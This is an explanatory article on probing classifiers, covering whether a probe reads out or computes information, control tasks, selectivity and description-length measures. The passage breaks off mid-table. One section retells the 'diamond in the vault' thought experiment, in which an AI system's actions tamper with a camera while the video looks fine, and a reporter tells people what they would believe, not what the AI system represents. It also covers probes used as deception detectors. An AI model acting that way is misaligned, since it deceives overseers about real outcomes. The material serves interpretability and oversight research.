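# Does a probe read out information from a neural network or compute it?

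## What is a probe, and why is a successful one ambiguous?

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen fact from the internal activations of a larger neural network. Researchers use probes to study what a network represents, for instance whether a language model tells nouns from verbs or true statements from false ones. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work on word vectors and translation systems in 2015 and 2016. Probes have since become a safety tool as well. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists probes for truthfulness, deception and high-stakes interactions. Probes are appealing because they add little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

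A probe's score alone doesn't show whether the probe reads a fact out of the network or computes it. When the probe predicts the fact well, the network may have already computed it, or the activations may contain only the information from which the probe computes it.

### From activations to a score

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results are called the layer's activations, or its representation of the input. In a language model, each layer produces a list of activations, called a vector, for each token in the text. A token is a word or part of one.

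A probing experiment involves two models, the network under study and the probe. The network has already learned its own task from its own data, such as predicting the next word or, in one of Belinkov's examples, judging whether a text is positive or negative. The experimenter freezes the network's weights so that training the probe won't change them, then runs a set of inputs through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each recorded vector gets a label, such as the part of speech of the word at that position, and the probe learns to predict the labels from the vectors.

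A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use the form

p = softmax(A h + b)

where h is the activation vector, A a table of weights and b a list of constants. Each possible label gets one weighted sum as its score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two labels this is ordinary logistic regression. An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the scores. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it is

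p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁ h))

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without that bend the two weight tables would collapse into one and the probe would be linear again. Both kinds are in current use. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains one of each at every layer of modern language models, to predict a word's dictionary form and its inflection.

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the probe's preferred label is correct. Log loss also takes confidence into account. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that gives 0.5 to each of two labels has a log loss of 1 bit per example. One that gives the correct label 0.99 has a log loss of about 0.01 bits, and one that gives it 0.01 has a log loss of about 6.6 bits. Training normally minimises log loss because accuracy changes in jumps and so has no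 useful gradient.

Experimenters compute these scores on held-out examples, which were not used to train the probe, so memorizing training examples doesn't raise the score. But the probe could still have learned a general rule for deriving the label, which would work on held-out examples too.

### Why a lossless representation supports any task

Many papers draw conclusions about the network directly from a probe's good score. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats held-out performance as a measure of how well the representations encode the property. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) assumes the conclusion in its definition of probes as classifiers that read out information the model represents.

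*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's blog version of the 2019 paper, distinguishes what researchers want to test from what a probe can test. Researchers want to know whether a network developed a notion of, say, part of speech by itself, and encodes it because it helps with the network's own task. A probe can test only whether the activations have features that predict the property and that a specific family of functions can use, given specific training on a specific dataset. These features must also work on held-out examples and do better than some baseline representation. A network can meet all of these conditions without having computed the property.

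Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task on it. If no two inputs produce the same activations, some function recovers the input from the activations. For any label that depends on the input alone, a second function computes the label from the input, and applying the two in sequence gives a perfect probe. A family of probes rich enough to contain this combined function, with enough examples to find it, will succeed whether or not the network did anything towards computing the label. Hewitt compares this to training an image classifier on a camera's pictures, which nobody would take as evidence that the camera had learned to classify images.

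*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models, almost surely map different prompts to different last-token activations, so they do not escape the argument by throwing information away. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the second case holds. Random initialisation avoids a set with no volume with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

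Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tried. Their recovery algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needed the activations at every position of a layer. Recovering a prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

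They regard the result as a sound basis for probing because it rules out missing information as the reason a probe fails. But the theorem makes a successful probe harder to interpret, because it also holds for an untrained network with random weights. The fact that the activations determine a label is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about that label.

The theorem does not mean that every probe can do every task, however. Different prompts can have representations that lie very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001, compared with 0.62 in the last. A weak probe, or one trained on few examples, may be unable to use such small differences. A probe's performance therefore depends on the probe as well as the network. An earlier paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang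 prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

An example small enough to calculate by hand shows the ambiguity without relying on very strong probes. Two independent fair coin flips give the bits b₁ and b₂. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Network A stores only b₁ and b₂ in its activations, while Network B also stores their exclusive-or as a third number. Both representations are lossless because they include both bits.

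Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this function famous in 1969, with a proof that single-layer networks cannot compute it; *Chapter 8* of a set of university lecture notes on neural networks tells the story. A linear probe is a single-layer network. On Network A it forms the score s = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c and gives the label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The four possible inputs get these scores:

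s₀₀ = c, s₁₀ = w₁ + c, s₀₁ = w₂ + c, s₁₁ = w₁ + w₂ + c

For any weights, s₀₀ + s₁₁ = s₁₀ + s₀₁. To classify all four inputs correctly, the probe would need both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible because a negative sum can't equal a positive one.

The equation also implies that the probe's average log loss is at least 1 bit. Let φ(t) = log₂(1 + e^t). The probe's loss is φ(s) on an input labelled 0 and φ(−s) on an input labelled 1, so its average loss is the average of φ at the four points s₀₀, s₁₁, −s₁₀ and −s₀₁. By the equation, these points add up to zero. Because φ curves upwards everywhere, its average over the points is at least its value at their mean, which is φ(0) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The probe reaches this minimum only when all its weights are zero and it answers 0.5 to every input. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming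 exercise for students of a deep learning textbook, fits a linear model to the four cases by least squares and also gets 0.5 everywhere.

A straight-line rule can look better when measured by accuracy. The "or" rule, "answer 1 if at least one bit is 1", is wrong only when both bits are 1. Its 75% accuracy is the best possible, since no line gets all four inputs right. Training a logistic probe doesn't favour this rule, because the probe would be most confident on the one input it gets wrong. With scores of −1, 1, 1 and 3, for example, the log loss is 1.44 bits, worse than guessing. But if the case of two 1s happens to be slightly rarer than the others in a finite sample, the fitted line can shift towards the "or" rule, raising accuracy to about 75% while log loss stays close to 1 bit.

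In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one researcher gave preliminary results for an internal language model. Probes scored above 90% on each of two features and at most 75% on their exclusive-or. As in the toy case, a probe could score 75% by detecting only "or", so a score that high is not evidence that the model stores the exclusive-or.

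On Network B, the linear probe puts all its weight on the third number and none on the two bits. With scores of −10 and 10, its log loss is below 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to do equally well on Network A. Let u = ReLU(b₁ + b₂) and v = ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1). Then u − 2v is 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the exclusive-or. The same probe works on Network B if it gives the third number no weight.

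| Probe | Network A (b₁, b₂) | Network B (b₁, b₂ and their exclusive-or) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, lowest possible log loss | 1 bit, as for a coin flip | close to 0 bits |
| Linear, highest possible accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| MLP with two hidden units | close to 0 bits, 100% | close to 0 bits, 100% |

On Network A, the MLP probe did the computation itself. *Chapter 11* of the same lecture notes describes how hidden units solve the problem by moving the input into new coordinates in which a straight line can separate the classes. Here those hidden units belong to the probe, and someone who saw only the probe's scores could not tell the two networks apart.

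Running a linear probe alongside the non-linear one helps, but the result still needs interpreting. *Model Internal Sleuthing* uses such comparisons to infer whether a property is encoded linearly or non-linearly. By that reasoning, Network A encodes the exclusive-or non-linearly, but one could equally say that Network A does not encode it and that the probe computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the same ambiguity. When only a complex probe succeeds, the representation may contain the property in a complicated form, or the property may merely be computable from it. We know the answer in the two-bit example because we constructed it, but with a language model the answer is usually what the experimenter was trying to find out.

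### Determined, easy to get, used

Belinkov found that researchers took good probe scores to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Without definitions, it is unclear which of at least three claims they meant: that the activations determine the answer, that the answer is easy to get from them, or that the network uses it.

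Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, for a reader with unlimited computation. The exclusive-or carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and the activations of either network remove all of it, so A and B are equal on this measure. For text, the activations can determine an answer that is still very hard to compute from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the fact that a language model's activations uniquely determine the input text, and treats computing that text efficiently as the whole difficulty.

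How easily a property can be extracted from a network depends on the probe. A linear probe can extract nothing about the exclusive-or from Network A and all of it from Network B, while an MLP probe with two hidden units does equally well on both. A claim that a property is "accessible" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of probes and the amount of training data. V-information, a version of mutual information for observers with limited computation, includes the probe family in its definition. Control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, show how well a given family can do by memorising.

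A fact can be easy to decode from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the later layers of Network B give the third number a weight of zero. The linear probe would remain perfectly accurate, but changing that number would not affect the network's output. Barez and colleagues mention that real networks may also contain unused information left over from earlier processing. Conversely, a later layer of Network A might compute the exclusive-or of the two bits and base the output on it, even though a linear probe at the earlier layer could not detect it. Belinkov notes that researchers in early probing work largely assumed that a network uses what a probe finds. Testing this assumption requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

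### The diamond in the vault

Confusing these questions can lead a linguist to publish a wrong claim about where a network handles grammar. The mistake matters more when people rely on a probe to find out what information an AI system has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a predictor, a model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. The report therefore proposes training a reporter, a model that answers questions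 such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor represents. A human simulator gives the answer that a person who saw only the video and the actions would believe. If the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

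A reporter is in effect a probe that takes questions, and the human simulator is a probe that computes. It computes an answer from the video and the actions, and that answer differs from what the predictor represents. Held-out accuracy does not expose the human simulator if people also understand the held-out cases. Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because a human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better than a direct translator does. The probe that did its own computing in the two-bit example at least got the right answer, whereas the human simulator goes wrong in exactly the cases for which people wanted a reporter. One family of proposals penalises reporters that do a lot of computing, in the hope that translating takes less computation than simulating a person.

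The story is a worst-case thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues assume a predictor that reasons with a tidy network of probabilities. They expect any real predictor to be messier, and they think this would make an honest reporter no easier to train. The same worry applies to the probes already used as deception detectors. A probe that reads out a model's own representation of deceiving someone could catch a lie that looks innocent in the text, while a probe that computes from the wording whether a conversation looks deceptive would miss it. Both could get the same score on a test set of obvious lies.

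## Can the probe also learn labels that mean nothing?

A probe can get a high score by memorising words. If the activations reveal which word the network is processing, and most words usually appear as one part of speech, the probe can store one tag per word and look it up. Held-out sentences don't prevent this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang trained it again on a control task, in which the labels mean nothing.

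### How to build a control task

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "dogs", which may occur many times in a text. To build a control task, the experimenter keeps the set of possible answers from the real task and independently draws one at random for each word type. Every occurrence of the word then gets that label. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these labels, and scores it on the same held-out sentences. Hewitt and Liang drew the labels in proportion to the frequency of the real tags, so a common tag stayed about as common in the control task.

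Here is a language with five words and four tags:

| Word type | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| we | pronoun | noun |
| watch | verb (noun in "the watch") | determiner |
| the | determiner | verb |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| bark | verb (noun in "the bark") | pronoun |

In "We watch the dogs", the control labels are noun, determiner, verb and verb. In "the watch", the real tag of "watch" changes to noun, but its control label is still determiner. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word from the activations and have stored that word's label.

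This puts a cap on the control score. Suppose the training sentences contain every word except "bark", and the test sentence is "We watch the dogs bark". A perfect memoriser gets four words right and has to guess the fifth. If all four labels are equally likely, the guess is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/4 = 85%. In general,

highest control accuracy = s + (1 − s) × g

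where s is the share of test words whose type occurs in the training data and g is the accuracy of guessing on the rest. The real task has no such cap. If the activations mark "bark" as a verb, a probe can tag it correctly without having seen it in training.

Selectivity compares the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity could have got much of its score by memorising. These results don't prove that it did, because the probe may have used a better signal when one was available. The control score depends on both the network and the probe, because a word's identity is easier to recover from some activations than from others.

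### The 2019 experiment

Hewitt and Liang tested the idea on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. ELMo has two layers that process a word in the context of its sentence. They trained the probes on activations from the first of these layers for 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which linguists have labeled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

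A second task was to predict dependency edges. In a dependency tree, each word except the root attaches to another word, called its head, as "the" attaches to "dogs" in "the dogs". The probe has to pick the head from all the words in the sentence. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. It used these rules instead of fixed positions because sentences differ in length. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words with a weighted sum of products of their activations.

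With 1,000 hidden units in each layer of the MLPs and nothing to restrain the probes, the results in per cent were:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
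| Dependency edges, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

On parts of speech, the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. From the real scores alone, the two probes would seem equally good evidence about ELMo. On dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer learned the meaningless attachments slightly better than the grammatical ones. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorising.

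The linear probes and MLPs also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each to tag parts of speech and compared their errors by hand. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the MLPs were doing some computing of their own.

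They then looked for ways to make probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer of the part-of-speech MLP from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its control accuracy to 80.6% and left its real accuracy at 97.2%, so selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. (The paper gives the size of this smaller layer as 10 units in its table but 45 in its text.) Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked especially well on dependency edges, where it raised the selectivity of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its real accuracy by about two points.

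Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech but lowered accuracy too much on dependency edges. The part-of-speech result suggests that the probe needs fewer examples to learn the tags than to learn a list of arbitrary labels. Codelength, which takes into account how hard the probe is to learn, relies on the same difference.

Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time. It didn't make the part-of-speech MLPs more selective. With one hidden layer, selectivity went from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early also made little difference on that task. On dependency edges, both methods helped some of the probes, and dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Experimenters usually choose such methods to narrow the gap between training and test scores. But a memorised label for a word works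 just as well in a test sentence, so this kind of memorising doesn't show up in that gap. None of the methods that did help worked over a broad range of settings, so an experimenter has to search for a selective MLP.

### Comparing layers and untrained networks

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a control task. They also tested a third representation, produced by running ELMo's word vectors through a network with random, untrained weights. The vectors themselves are trained, but they represent each word without its context, so this representation contains nothing learned about how words combine. In the table below, the control scores are the real scores minus the reported selectivities.

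| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because the first layer is closer to the input, the probe can more easily identify the word from that layer's activations and use its identity to help predict the part of speech.

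The reversal is a good reason to distrust the first layer's small lead, but it is weaker evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer's selectivity is higher because its control score is lower, and a layer's control score can fall just because the layer has lost information about which word it has. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective with every probe, but their table has an exception. For dependency edges with the bilinear probe, the first layer has higher accuracy (89.7 to 84.5) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 to 6.2).

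An older check than the control task keeps the original labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained one. If a probe does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score is no evidence that the network learned the property in training. On parts of speech, a probe on the untrained network scores within a point of one on ELMo's first layer and about the same as one on the second. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had found nearly the same in 2018, though Hewitt and Liang report that the trained networks in that earlier study did clearly better when the probes had fewer training examples. On dependency edges, however, the bilinear probe scores 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and only 79.9% on the untrained network.

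The same figures are weak evidence of how much the MLP computes by itself. On dependency edges, replacing the bilinear probe with an MLP adds 6.6 points on the untrained network, 5.0 on ELMo's second layer and 2.8 on its first. The MLP helps most where the network has done least, as we would expect if the MLP does some of the computation the network hasn't. But higher scores also leave less room for improvement, which could also explain the pattern.

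Linear probes need the untrained baseline too, because a random layer can do useful computing by accident. Take the two bits b₁ and b₂ from the exclusive-or example, and add one unit with random weights of opposite sign, say u = ReLU(b₁ − b₂). This unit is 1 only when b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0. Now b₂ − b₁ + 2u equals the exclusive-or on all four inputs:

| b₁ | b₂ | u | b₂ − b₁ + 2u |
|---|---|---|---|
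| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe that failed on the bits alone would now classify every input correctly, although nobody trained the network. Any other weights of opposite sign would also work, and half of all random units have them if positive and negative weights are equally likely. An experimenter who probed only the trained network could easily attribute this result to training.

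### A probe that computes a rule can pass

The control labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. A probe that solves the real task by computing a general rule may be bad at memorizing, so it can be highly selective even if it computes the answer entirely rather than reading it out from the network.

Suppose the two bits vary from sentence to sentence and are independent of the word being processed. As before, the MLP probe with two hidden units predicts the exclusive-or with 100% accuracy on both Network A, which stores only the bits, and Network B, which also stores the answer. On a control task with two equally likely labels, its accuracy is about 50%, because the activations contain no information about the word. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points on both networks, the maximum for two balanced labels, even though the probe computes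 the exclusive-or itself on Network A.

Suppose instead that the language has four words and that each word always has the same two bits. There are 16 ways to give four words one of two labels, and the same MLP can learn all of them, so it scores 100% on both the real task and the control task, and its selectivity is zero. The MLP does the same computation as before, but its selectivity has dropped by 50 points because the answer now depends on the word alone. A linear probe can learn 14 of the 16 labellings perfectly and gets at most 75% on the other two, which are the exclusive-or and its opposite. Its control accuracy averages up to 96.9%, so even with the best possible score of 75% on the real task, its selectivity is about −22.

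Selectivity thus measures how well a probe can do by memorising word types, as Hewitt and Liang intended. It can't show in general whether the network or the probe worked out the answer. Detecting a probe that computes rules would require a control made of arbitrary rules, such as the exclusive-or of two stored bits that the network's task doesn't require it to combine. If the probe learned those rules as easily as the real one, its success on the real rule would be little evidence that the network computes that rule.

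A study of robots shows that a probe can also pass a control and still predict something other than its label suggests. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They probed it for task progress, the share of the task still to be done. As a control, they trained MLPs of many sizes on shuffled labels. Even the large MLPs did much better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the result reflects something about the layer.

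But when they changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there, the output of their linear probe at that layer hardly changed. The probe explained 95% of the variance in progress on ordinary data, probably using the images alone. A probe trained at a later layer with swapped instructions responded to the change, but it explained only 33%.

Their control also differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which gives all occurrences of a word the same label so that what the probe memorises can carry over to new examples. If an experimenter instead shuffles labels example by example, nothing carries over. Every probe, however large, would then fail the control on held-out data, and the gap would not measure the probe's capacity.

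### Is character counting exempt?

In some experiments no word occurs in both the training and the test data. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked why language models are bad at questions such as how many times the letter p occurs in "apple". The models they tested did little better than guessing among the answers 1, 2 and 3. Yet linear probes predicted the correct count from the activations at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count internally and then fail to give it.

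They did not run control tasks, and argue that these don't fit their experiment. They trained each probe for a single letter and kept all test words out of its training data, so memorised counts would not help on the test words. The count also depends on the spelling, which a probe can't get from the identity of a token it has never seen. A linear probe also has little capacity to memorise.

They are right about memorising. With no shared words, s in the formula above is zero, so a probe can do no better than guessing on the control, and running it would only confirm that. The probes' success on new words also shows that the activations carry information about spelling in a form that works across words.

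It doesn't follow that the model has counted the letters. Counting is adding, and a linear probe adds. Suppose the activations contain one number for each position in the word, equal to 1 if the letter there is p and 0 otherwise. The sum S of these numbers is the count, but in this example the network never computes it. A linear probe can give each possible count c the score

c × S − c²/2

which is highest when c equals S. For "apple" S is 2, and the scores for the counts 0 to 3 are 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the probe answers 2. Datta and colleagues' probe has no constant term to supply the c²/2, but any activation that stays nearly the same from word to word can take its place.

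For a word of several tokens, the network must at least have carried information about the earlier letters to the last token, because the probe reads only from that token. That information could be a finished count or the separate letters. Keeping the training and test words separate removes the problem that control tasks address, but not the exclusive-or problem. It also doesn't show how well a probe could count from the spelling itself, which requires a comparison with the input text.

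### Controls for other shortcuts

Other researchers have adapted control tasks to shortcuts that have little to do with memorised words. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for the answers to simple prompts in the activations of six language models. One task was to name the typical colour of an object. An MLP probe was tested on objects that were not in its training data, and its answer counted as correct if the right colour was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. It scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on all six models, which looks like strong evidence that the models represent the colour.

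Nadaf also trained the same MLP on randomly shuffled answers, and it scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are only a few common colours, so a probe can ignore the activations, always list the most frequent colours and be right about 88% of the time. Nadaf had required a selectivity of at least 0.05, and so rejected all six results. Memorising the training objects could not have helped the probe, because the test objects were new. The control worked here because shuffling doesn't change how often each colour appears.

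One result that passed came from a probe for the first letter of a word in a version of the model Gemma 2. The probe scored 0.91 on the real answers and 0.35 on the control. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the letter in a nonlinear form. The control makes it unlikely that the probe relied on frequent answers as a shortcut, but an MLP could still have derived the letter from other information about the word, just as it can compute the exclusive-or of two bits.

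In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied activations from a chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons step by step before it answers. They copied activations from each position in the chain into a second run, in which the same model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was right. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activations. Activations from early in the chain led to right answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far along the chain an activation came from.

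The paper uses two controls. In the origin control, all activations from the same position get one random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer show which questions succeeded. The scores below are averages over 25 reasoning tasks. Each is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

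| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position explains only a small part of the result. The probe beat the within-position control on every task with both models. On the cause-judging task with Qwen, though, it led by only 0.04 and scored slightly below the origin control. The within-position control is more informative than the origin control because it keeps the suspected shortcut at its real strength and removes everything else. But an experimenter has to suspect a particular shortcut before building such a control, and neither control shows that the model itself represents whether the copying will succeed.

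Selectivity can also be negative when a probe has found something. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two small language models through 19 stages of training. They used linear probes and measured how decodable each property was by its selectivity. Selectivity was negative at every stage in both models for dependency length (the direction and distance from a word to its head) and dependency depth (the number of steps from a word to the root of the dependency tree).

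Wang and colleagues explain that the control labels depend only on the identity of a word, which a linear probe can easily get from the activations. The length of a dependency depends mostly on the rest of the sentence, so the control labels were easier to learn than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the negative values don't mean that the models learned nothing about sentence structure. Zero selectivity is therefore not a natural dividing line between properties a network has and properties it lacks.

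Their other tasks distort the scale in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues trained some probes to predict how frequent a word or a short sequence of words is, and tested them on sequences that were not in the training data. They scored these probes by R², the share of the variance that a probe explains, which is negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the average. Because the training and test data shared no sequences, the control probes could not learn anything that helped on the test, and their R² was always below zero. Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real score, and for some tasks higher than 1, the score of a perfect probe. The difference between a selectivity of 0.3 on one task and 0.6 on another may therefore reflect only how hard the two controls were.

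## How much data and description does the readout need?

Selectivity depends on which control task the experimenter builds. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that doesn't need one. They measured, in bits, how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. If the activations have clear structure that matches the labels, a simple probe should find it after a few examples. Arbitrary labels should take a larger probe or more examples. In a blog post about the paper, Voita (2020) adds that tuning a probe until it fails one control task doesn't show whether the same settings suit any other task.

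### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a list of activations, but only Alice has the label for each. The measure is the smallest number of bits she can use to send Bob the labels. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits she needs.

Suppose first that Alice and Bob already share a trained probe. A code gives each possible message its own string of zeros and ones, and Bob can tell where a message ends if no string is the beginning of another. A string of ℓ bits then uses up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all possible strings, namely those that start with it. These fractions can't add up to more than 1, so Alice can treat them as probabilities. If the probe gives a message the probability p, she gives it a string of −log₂ p bits, rounded up. The probability of a whole list of labels is the product of the single probabilities,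 and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

codelength = −log₂ p(y₁ | h₁) − log₂ p(y₂ | h₂) − … − log₂ p(yₙ | hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the activation vector of example i and yᵢ is its label. This is the probe's log loss, added up over the examples instead of averaged.

Without a probe, Alice could treat all K labels as equally likely and send the n labels in n log₂ K bits. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, that is about 5.5 bits per word. Compression is this uniform codelength divided by the actual one, so a compression of 1 means that using the activations saved no bits. Compared with a code based only on how common each label is, the average saving per label can't exceed the mutual information between the activations and the label.

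But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the codelength must include the bits needed to get it to him. Otherwise, Alice could train a huge probe that memorises every label, and then send the labels in almost no bits. Voita and Titov count the bits for the probe in two ways.

### The variational code: sending the weights

Alice can send the probe's weights first and the labels afterwards. Before the transmission, she and Bob agree on a prior, a probability distribution α that says which weights they expect. Sending one weight w to a precision ε then costs −log₂(α(w) × ε) bits. Sending every weight precisely is wasteful, because many weights hardly affect the predictions. The variational code therefore specifies each weight only roughly, by a distribution β over its possible values:

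codelength = KL(β ‖ α) + average cost of the labels when the weights come from β

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far β departs from the prior. Training adjusts β to minimize the sum. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the result is an upper bound on the description length, since a better β might give a shorter code.

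Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Specifying the weight as 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits, and specifying it with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes about 6.6. A weight left at the prior takes no bits. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore have a short description if only a few of them matter. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours switching off whole units, so their training also shrinks the probe.

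### The online code: retraining on growing blocks

Alice can also avoid sending any weights. She and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training method. Alice sends a first small block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, n, the total is

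codelength = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (log loss on each later block, summed over its labels, of the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the amount sent. A probe that learns slowly makes more mistakes on the early blocks, so their labels take more bits to send. The probe's share of the online codelength is the total minus the bits needed to send the labels if Bob had the final probe from the start.

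A dataset of 16 examples is small enough to encode by hand. It uses four words, and the activations reveal both the word and one stored bit, which is 0 for the first and third words and 1 for the second and fourth. Alice sends two labels for the first two words, then two for the other two words, then four and finally eight, with all four words equally common in each of the last two blocks. There are two possible labels. The probe looks at one feature, either the bit or the word, and gives a label the probability

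(times this feature value came with this label + 1) / (times this feature value occurred + 2)

With an easy rule, the label is simply the stored bit, and the probe counts by bit. With random labels per word, as in a control task, the probe counts by word. With coin flips, every example gets a new random label, and the probe counts by bit. Suppose the coin flips come out as 1 0, then 0 0, then 0 1 1 1, then 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1. The costs in bits are:

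| Examples | Easy rule | Random label per word | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
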